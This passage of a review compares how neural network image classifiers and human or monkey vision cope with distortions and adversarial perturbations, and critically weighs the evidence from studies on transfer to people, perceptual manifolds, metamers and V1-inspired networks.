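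The researchers also tested whether the hardest pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. They trained one large vision transformer further on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. (The Stickers figures are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by distortion strength averages to about 45% before the extra training and 61% after.) The pictures evidently contained enough information for a model to learn to use. As in 2018, training on the exact distortion helped a great deal, this time with a much stronger network that had already been trained on web-scale data.

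Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now succeed by using different strategies from people. Their main evidence is that κ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 (a chart caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45). This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. On Luminance Checkerboard, where the best model scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%, κ could not exceed about 0.03 even if people missed every picture that the model missed. Also, only one person saw each picture, so the experiment can't measure how closely people agree with one another.

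### Errors at equal difficulty

The 2021 data do allow that comparison, because several people saw the same pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets and dealt with a further problem, that a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise have no common scale. They graded each distortion by how much it hurt human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}, \qquad l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

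Here a is accuracy and l is a stretched version of it that spreads out scores near 100%. The bars mark averages for distorted (d) and undistorted (ud) pictures, and s is the standard deviation of l for undistorted pictures. There, l averaged about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 50%, where l is zero, would therefore score about −7.6.

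A statistical clustering method sorted the distortions into four groups by this score. "Reference" distortions hardly affected people, "near" ones lowered their accuracy moderately, "far" ones lowered it severely, and "extreme" ones reduced them to guessing. The extreme group is useless for comparing errors, and the researchers warn that earlier averages that included it may have been misleading.

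They then compared the errors of 31 models with people's, using κ and a measure of how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category. They divided each model's result by the result for pairs of people, so a score of 1 means that a model's errors are as similar to people's as people's errors are to one another's.

In the near group, convolutional networks and vision-language models (networks such as CLIP that learn from images and text together) erred more like people than vision transformers did, even though vision transformers were often more accurate on easy pictures. In the far group, vision transformers and vision-language models erred more like people than convolutional networks did. The κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero on strong blur and strong noise, though part of that fall may reflect their low accuracy on these images.

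No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. This is better evidence for a difference in strategy than a low κ alone, because it accounts for how much people disagree. However, the estimate of human agreement comes from only four people per condition. The ranking of the model families is also hard to interpret because the vision-language models had much larger training sets than nearly all the others. Their advantage could come from language, the amount of data, or both.

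### Tests of recent multimodal models

Li and colleagues also used LAION-C to test general-purpose multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% respectively. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best people averaged 55.2%.

Tests of 2026 models mostly use harder tasks than naming an object. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) added increasing noise to the pictures in spatial-reasoning problems. At the strongest noise, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score was almost unchanged, going from 64.1% to 64.0%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 62.4% to 56.2%. The eight other models lost between 1 and 5 percentage points. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports that, on questions about scientific charts, noise lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points, but rotating the chart lowered it by 21. Rotation also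 makes labels harder to read, so this loss may have little to do with recognising shapes.

*DistortBench* (2026) compares people and models on a different skill, naming the distortion itself. The majority answer of a group of people was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best model and 51.6% for GPT-5.4. The human figure comes from only 233 pictures, so the lead over the best model is not conclusive. An observer could also be poor at naming a distortion and still recognize what the picture shows.

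These scores, like those from 2018 to 2025, come from still pictures. In the laboratory studies, people saw each picture briefly and had only 16 possible answers. They could not move closer or wait for the object to move, as they would outdoors. A wider choice of answers might lower people's scores or models' scores more, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

Blur may be a remaining weak point for machines. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests whether models can work out how to use appliances. Strong blur cut Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 55.0% to 38.5%. Blur was also one of the five conditions in which people still outperformed models in 2021, and the only distortion on which training with repainted pictures made models perform worse. But people might struggle with a blurred control panel too, and measuring the gap would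 require giving them the same task with the same blur.

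## Adversarial perturbations tested on people and monkeys

Attackers can compute the gradient of a network's error because they have its weights. Nobody has the equivalent for a brain, so nobody has attacked a person the way researchers routinely attack classifiers. People seem almost immune to adversarial perturbations, either because biological vision resists them or because nobody has yet found ones that work.

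Experimenters work around the problem by computing a perturbation against networks and then showing the altered picture to a person. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others, so some might also fool people. If one doesn't, a different perturbation still might, so error rates from these experiments are minimum estimates of how often a better attack could fool people.

### Errors at a glance

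Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make it as easy as possible for perturbations to transfer from networks to people. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitated the eye by blurring the picture outside the centre of gaze. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255 per pixel, four times the usual limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masks, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

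Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture. On networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted one changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

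In another condition, the perturbation budget was 40/255 and neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted category more than half the time, so the perturbation evidently carried some information about that category and did not just spoil the picture.

People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain's feedback connections may correct the error if they have time to act, or people may remain vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found by attacking networks without such connections. The experiment doesn't establish which is right. Large perturbations may also cause part of the effect by hiding useful details. In an untimed version of the cat-and-dog task, Veerabadran and colleagues found an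 error rate of 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with inverted ones, and they accept that hidden details may have contributed.

### A slight preference between two pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbation limits, from 2/255 to 16/255, and gave people unlimited time. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and had to choose which looked more like a given category.

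In the best-controlled version, the photograph belonged to neither of the categories participants were asked about. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and another towards a different category. When asked which copy looked more cat-like, people tended to pick the first, and when asked about the other category, they tended to pick the second. They can't just have been choosing the more distorted picture, because their choice changed with the question. But the preference was small. Across the four limits on perturbation size, the 389 participants followed the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. At the 2/255 limit, they followed it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network.

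That network was not among those used to make the perturbations, so the researchers had no direct access to it either. This makes the comparison fairer than most and suggests that people really are much less sensitive to these perturbations. The comparison is still not quite equal, because networks resemble each other more than they resemble a brain.

This experiment shows a bias in a forced choice, which is different from a change in what someone sees. A person who sees two omelettes must still pick one, and a very faint cue can decide which. When people classified single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so they were robust by the usual definition. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment falls in between, because people gave wrong answers when the right one was available, but mainly when they saw the picture only briefly.

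### Guessing the machine's label

Forced choices also complicated a dispute about "fooling" images, patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. They test whether people and networks interpret strange patterns alike. They don't test whether people resist perturbations, because they aren't made by slightly changing photographs.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labeled each image and asked them to guess the label. When people chose between the machine's label and one other, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. The researchers ran eight experiments, some with altered photographs and handwritten digits, and concluded that human intuition was a surprisingly good guide to how machines would label images.

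Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way the original paper counted agreement. For most experiments it gave the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant could pass by matching the machine on only two of 48 images. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The reply therefore calculated average agreement from the same data:

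| Task | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
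| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments chose the machine's label for as many as half of the images. Agreement also varied widely between images. One image that the machine labelled a chain-link fence looked like one, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternatives offered alongside the network's label. One of their ten images contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it a volcano. When the alternatives could share such features, as a lighter or a missile might, people chose the network's label for 28.5% of images, against 25% by chance. With random alternatives, they chose it for 49.8%. The network was more than 99% confident of its label with all 1,000 categories available. So people do pick up some of the same cues, such as colour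 and curvature, but these mostly help them rule out unlikely answers. The agreement in the earlier experiments is real, but it is poor evidence that people see the objects that the network identifies.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The strongest effects on people come from changing which network the perturbations are computed against. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations against ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked them to choose from nine animal categories, which always included the original one.

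They limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, the size is

$$\|\delta\|_{2} = \sqrt{\sum_{j}\delta_{j}^{2}}$$

where δ<sub>j</sub> is the change to value j. Their pictures had 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels, three colours), so moving every value by 8/255 gives a size of about 12. Their main budget of 30 equals a change of about 20/255 at every value, although the attacker may spend more on some parts of the picture than on others. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

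At a budget of 30, perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, versus about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

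This is much better evidence of a change in what people see than a preference between two pictures of omelettes, because people could have kept the original answer and usually didn't. But they couldn't answer "unclear", so some of the 90% may have been guesses about pictures in which they no longer recognised anything.

It is less clear that people were wrong. If a perturbation makes a dog look like a bird, "bird" may now be the right answer. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Tramèr and colleagues that budgets above about 20 are too generous, because an attacker could then fool people by pasting in an object from another category, without using a model. The main results of Gaziv and colleagues used budgets above that limit, but with their best network,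 people already chose the target category 10% of the time at a budget of about 9.

The researchers also compared people with a second adversarially trained network of the same design, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. Disrupting people as much as this network took a perturbation about twice as large. That gap is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, probably because adversarially trained networks draw the boundaries between categories where they make more sense to people. The remaining factor of two could be real resistance or a result of the attackers' imperfect model of human vision.

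### Single neurons in monkey cortex

Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack by recording from electrodes in a monkey's IT cortex while they built the perturbations. The monkey looked at a fixed point while pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each. The researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the response at each recording site. They used its gradients to compute perturbations, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days. Under the tightest limit on perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

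Their measure was the largest change in response that they could produce, relative to the site's normal variation:

$$\tilde{s}_{i}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_{i}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2}\le\varepsilon}\left|r_{i}(x)-r_{i}(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here r<sub>i</sub>(x) is the response of site i to picture x, and σ<sub>i</sub> is how much that response varies across ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ<sub>i</sub> makes a neuron's firing rate comparable with a network unit's output.

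The 21 sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The second difference may be larger than measured, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons. The comparison comes from a small number of sites in one animal.

The neurons responded even to perturbations with a budget of 1, which is too small to turn a single pixel from black to white (that takes 1.73). When people briefly saw two pictures and had to say whether they were identical, they detected a change of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. At a budget of about 4 on average, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as one from its favourite category. At a budget of 10, it produced 310 spikes per second, compared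 with 216 for the favourite category. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like the favourite category.

It is unclear why people's answers stay stable under perturbations that strongly affect the neurons thought to support those answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons, either within IT or in the areas that receive its output. Later results from Gaziv and colleagues lend some support to the first idea, but they required larger perturbations than the smallest ones that affected the neurons.

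The second idea is easier to reconcile with both sets of results. Each perturbation targeted a single recording site. A large change in one site's response doesn't necessarily push thousands of neurons towards the same wrong answer, and one odd signal could have little effect on an area that pools their activity. The monkey also had no recognition task, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these pictures would have changed its judgement. Yuan and colleagues (2020) did test judgements in an earlier experiment. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, they used a network fitted to face-selective neurons to push pictures towards a chosen category, and both people and monkeys responded as predicted. But the changes were clearly visible, with perturbation budgets between 21 and 43.

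Noise in neurons may also make vision more robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that when a network's units respond with random variation, as neurons do, the responses to original and perturbed pictures overlap. A later stage then has trouble telling them apart, which limits the damage an attacker can do. Too much noise, however, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. This result comes from artificial networks for vision and hearing, so it only suggests how brains might use noise.

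### The human ceiling and the 8/255 budget

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have a ceiling of about 90%, because some attacks within the 8/255 budget seem to change what a picture shows. That figure comes from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best network scored 73.71% and misclassified 2,629 attacked pictures. Three members of the research team classified these pictures by eye. If people would also recognise all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% overall.

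This estimate happened to match a prediction that the researchers had made in a different way. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the error L. For training pictures of perfect quality, it reduces to

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. However large N and D become, the error E remains, and it corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance by scale alone would have taken about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That forecast applies to one family of networks and the training methods of 2024. Still, the record has barely risen since, to the 75.28% in Bunzel's 2026 tally.

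The human figure of 90.46% is not directly comparable to the network's robust accuracy, because the researchers computed the perturbations to fool the network. An attack designed for people might lower their score further. On the other hand, some of the pictures were hard even before they were perturbed. The raters' accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than one in ten of the originals.

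The researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because fewer than two of the four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the original label and no person gave it confidently. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the picture seemed to show a different object. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

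*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also argues that changes of 8/255 can alter what people see. Fort had co-developed a defense that other researchers reported breaking almost completely. Their program started each round of the attack from the already altered picture, so the changes could add up to 160/255, a mistake the researchers acknowledged. With changes limited to 8/255, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, and noticed that some of the successful attacks also seemed to fool people. He showed two of the altered pictures to a lecture audience, along with a short list of categories. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two pictures and the short list may have influenced the answers.

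Two studies tested whether people could tell that pictures had been altered, which doesn't settle whether they would name the wrong object. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected larger ones fairly often. The paper prints the limit for the larger ones as "4.8", which probably means 4/255 and 8/255. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study with 346 participants, none of six attacks with no limit on pixel changes produced alterations that people reliably overlooked.

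Bartoldson and colleagues make a good case that changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 is sometimes enough to change the object a person sees in a tiny picture, but the evidence is weaker for full-sized photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues found few errors at twice that limit. Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects, but they limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel value. They also tried a per-pixel limit and thought the pictures looked similarly altered, but they judged this by eye.

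## What models accept as members of a category

A small perturbation to an image can change a classifier's answer without changing a person's. One explanation is that a network's categories contain a vast number of images that no person would put there, so any photograph is very close to one of them. An earlier explanation is that classifiers rely on faint patterns in photographs that people can't see but that do predict the label.

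### Predictive but fragile features

The earlier account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. In a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

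$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Some features help to predict the label but are fragile, meaning that an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image. Networks learn these features too, because ordinary training rewards anything that helps to predict the label.

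To show that such features exist, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture towards a randomly chosen category and relabelled it as that category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with a dog perhaps labelled "ship". A new network trained on them scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbation was almost the only link between each training picture and its label, so it must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of that category.

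The perturbations might also have added a little robust evidence for the new label. A stricter version of the experiment deals with this by giving every category one fixed wrong label, for example by labeling all dogs as cats. A network that relied on what people see would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the trained network scored 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building training pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, so fragility depends partly on the training data. Networks trained on the same data can learn the same fragile patterns, which would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

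This account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations built by Preetum Nakkiran that fool a network but contain nothing useful for a new network to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

### The size of a network's category

Salvatore and colleagues looked at categories as a whole. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

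$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^{D} \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the members of this set, so the researchers sampled it. They started from random noise, followed the gradient to raise the probability of c, kept every pixel value within its permitted range, and stopped as soon as the probability passed the threshold. They repeated this from up to a million noise images.

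They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

Here λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the images along the j-th of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single direction and D if they vary equally along all of them.

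| Network and category | Values per image | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, average category | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a truck" | 3,072 | 2,652 | 11 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
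| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

Another method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. This method underestimates large dimensions, so the true gap is probably wider.

The sampled images looked like noise to people. CLIP's result for random letters was indistinguishable from its results for real descriptions, so the size of the set seems to have little to do with what the words mean. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and the researchers required a score of 0.6. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a vague description such as "an image of a cat", so the CLIP sets leave out ordinary photographs and are not quite what CLIP "accepts". The experiment does show how easily noise can be adjusted to outscore a real picture.

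### Why a larger set lies closer to every image

A random spot in a room is usually closer to a wire stretched across the room than to a particular nail, and closer still to a sheet hung from wall to wall. You may have to move in all three dimensions to reach the nail, but only in one to reach the sheet, because the sheet extends across the other two.

The same reasoning works for images. The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random images averages D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. If a set extends far enough in d directions, only the other D − d directions add to the distance. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with a typical radius R:

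$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

The second term is needed because a random image may lie beyond the set's edge. With radii that give the ellipsoid roughly the volume of an ordinary network's category, the squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in every dimension.

A squared distance of 50 is still much more than an attacker needs. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore explains why a larger set should be closer, but not why successful perturbations are so small. In real networks, the measured squared distance from random noise to the images found by the sampling procedure fell from about 600 for the smallest sets towards zero for the largest. Distances from natural photographs were slightly shorter.

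The researchers also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The accepted sets of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions, though even the best had a participation ratio of about 250. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios of about 1,400 or more in every category, and its samples were unrecognisable. The samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy included a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from categories with ratios of 140 or less. The link between robustness and dimension also appeared in ImageNet networks.

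This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that fewer dimensions cause robustness, since adversarial training could produce both. A better test would train a network directly for smaller accepted sets and then attack it.

The sampling method also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It starts from noise and stops when the network's confidence reaches the threshold. If that takes only a tiny adjustment, the sampled image is still almost pure noise, which varies about equally in every direction. A high participation ratio and a short distance can both result from how little the noise had to change, so they are not independent confirmations of the theory.

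The fixed 90% threshold may also explain part of the trend across the 18 networks. Robust networks typically give even correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, so few of those pictures would pass the threshold. Even so, an ordinary network will confidently name an object in noise after a very small adjustment to the noise, while people see nothing there.

### Noisy photographs and the human category

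Another weakness of the comparison with people is that it leaves out noisy photographs. Salvatore and colleagues define the human side as natural images that people would confidently classify, and measure its dimension from ordinary photographs. But people still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise, whichever pixels the noise changes, so the full set of images they accept as cats extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions.

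The objection weakens the participation ratio less than one might expect, because the ratio gives little weight to directions with little variation. Suppose that cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, with a variance of 20 in each (an invented but plausible figure), so that their ratio is 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every value raises the ratio to about 10.3. Even an equal blend of photograph and uniform noise would have a ratio of about 51. People also accept drawings, silhouettes and toys as cats, which would add more variation, but it isn't obvious that including them would bring the ratio near 3,060.

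A set can also have many dimensions without being close to everything. In the formula above, a set that extends in all 3,072 directions but has a radius of 1 is still at a squared distance of about 468 from a random image, nearly as far away as a single point. The human category could be like this, with a thin layer of noisy versions around each recognisable cat and no members close to photographs of dogs. A network's category is dangerous because it is wide in thousands of directions. The noisy photograph is therefore evidence against the headline comparison of dimensions, but much weaker evidence against the claim that networks' categories come too close to other things.

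Salvatore and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to the fragile-features explanation. They argue that if fragile features were the whole cause, adversarial training would not shrink the entire accepted set as it does. But the two explanations seem compatible. A network that relies on faint patterns will accept any image containing them, including noise, which would make its category enormous. Adversarial training discourages the network from using those patterns, which could shrink the category.

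### Model metamers

Another way to compare categories, which avoids having to estimate dimensions, is to ask people about images that a network treats as equivalent. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two different mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's internal responses to a natural image at a chosen stage, then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same responses. Every later stage also responded to the two images in nearly the same way, and the network gave both the same label.

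People saw the metamers and chose from 16 categories. They recognised those from early stages well, but their accuracy on those from late stages was close to chance. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either, so the problem isn't just a preference for texture.

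Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images.

Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that when other networks could recognise a metamer, people usually could too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that adjusting an image to fit several convolutional networks in turn could produce recognisable metamers even from late stages, which suggests that the networks' individual differences had partly cancelled out.

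In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for more extreme images, as different as possible from a reference picture while roughly preserving a network's response for one category. They then asked 25 people to name the images. People recognised more images from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one, but the advantage shrank when the researchers maximised the difference in the network's deep layers instead of in the pixels. This drop may depend on the type of adversarial training. The network in this test was trained on image changes limited in total size. When a network was trained with a limit on the change to each pixel instead, other networks recognised its deep-layer images at least as well as its other images.

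### Controversial stimuli

Images that look like noise are a somewhat unfair test of a classifier, because it is trained to tell cats from trucks but not from meaningless patterns, and it usually can't answer "none of these". Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore used images with object-like forms that people could mostly agree on in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

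They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and made "controversial stimuli", images built so that two classifiers confidently disagree. An image generator trained on ImageNet produced candidates. For each pair of classifiers, f and g, and each pair of categories, A and B, a search program adjusted the generator's input to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

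This is small only when f is confident of A and g is confident of B. The researchers used eight categories, including lion, race car and garbage truck, and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement for each combination, which gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between A and B with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

On images built to target it, each classifier predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers were also near chance on images where all ten people agreed.

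These figures look so bad partly because of how the images were selected. The two classifiers in each pair always disagree on these images, and people must choose one of their two answers, so every response agrees with exactly one classifier. The scores within each pair therefore add up to 100%, and the average for all four classifiers must be 50%. The four could not all have scored well, even if they had been much more like people on ordinary photographs.

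An individual classifier could still have scored well. In simulations where one classifier's preferences determined the human answers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. If one of the real classifiers had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. It is therefore informative that no real classifier stood out and that people sided with the two classifiers in each pair about equally often.

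Reznik and colleagues also showed the same images to 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had played no part in making or choosing them. These classifiers' average was therefore not forced to be 50%, and it was 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average. The gap of 14 percentage points is much smaller than in the main test, but it is better evidence of a general difference between robust networks and people.

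The test probably still overstates the difference on everyday pictures, because the researchers chose images that divide robust networks, and many of the 17 networks had similar designs to the original four. The networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they had no shared alternative to the human categories. People may also have individual blind spots that this test could not reveal.

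### Robustness without human-like categories

Adversarial training teaches a model only to handle small changes to its training pictures. It provides little guidance on where the boundary between two categories should be for pictures that differ more. Metamers and controversial stimuli are out-of-distribution images, so these results don't mean that adversarial training failed at its own task.

Adversarial training does make networks somewhat more like people. People recognise the metamers of trained networks more easily, and perturbations generated from these networks also affect people. But among adversarially trained networks, the categories of more robust ones aren't clearly more human-like. Feather and colleagues compared 25 such networks and found only a weak correlation between robustness and how well people recognised their metamers (0.31, not statistically significant). They also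 found that people recognised one network's metamers much more easily than those of another that was about equally robust. The first network had filters that keep fine detail from being distorted when the network shrinks an image, while the second had a first stage modelled on V1.

Reznik and colleagues tested 17 networks and found no significant relationship between robustness and agreement with people. The networks' robust accuracy ranged from about 39% to 61% at a budget of 4/255. Both studies tested so few networks that they could have missed a modest relationship.

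## Networks modelled on the visual cortex

Adversarial training makes a network robust by showing it examples of the attacks it must withstand. Animals get no such training, so some researchers have studied the visual system to find what makes it robust. They build part of that system into a network, or train the network to respond as recorded neurons do. If a particular mechanism makes biological vision robust, a network that has it should cope better with altered pictures, and removing the mechanism should undo the gain.

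### A first stage set from monkey data

The best-known network of this kind is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) describe in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. It grew out of a comparison of 30 networks, in which the researchers measured how well each network's internal responses predicted those of 102 neurons in macaque V1. They then attacked the networks with tiny image changes, altering each pixel value by at most a quarter of one step out of 255 or applying similarly small limits on other measures of change. The better a network predicted V1, the more accurate it stayed under attack (r = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Three of the networks were adversarially trained, and these predicted V1 better than all the others, so robustness might lead to V1-like responses and not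 the reverse. Without those three, the correlation was still 0.73.

To test the idea directly, the researchers replaced the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. A picture passes through this model in three steps, starting with a bank of oriented filters. Each is a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$G(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi)$$

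Here x′ and y′ are positions within the patch, rotated to the filter's preferred angle. The two σ values set the size of the patch, f sets how narrow the stripes are, and φ sets where they fall. The researchers drew the angles, sizes and stripe widths at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys, and kept these values fixed during training.

The second step imitates two types of V1 neuron. Half of the 512 filter channels act as simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half act as complex cells, each of which combines the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. This means a complex cell's response hardly changes when an edge moves slightly.

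The third step adds noise. A real V1 neuron doesn't respond identically to the same picture twice, and the variance of its spike count roughly equals the average count. The model copies this:

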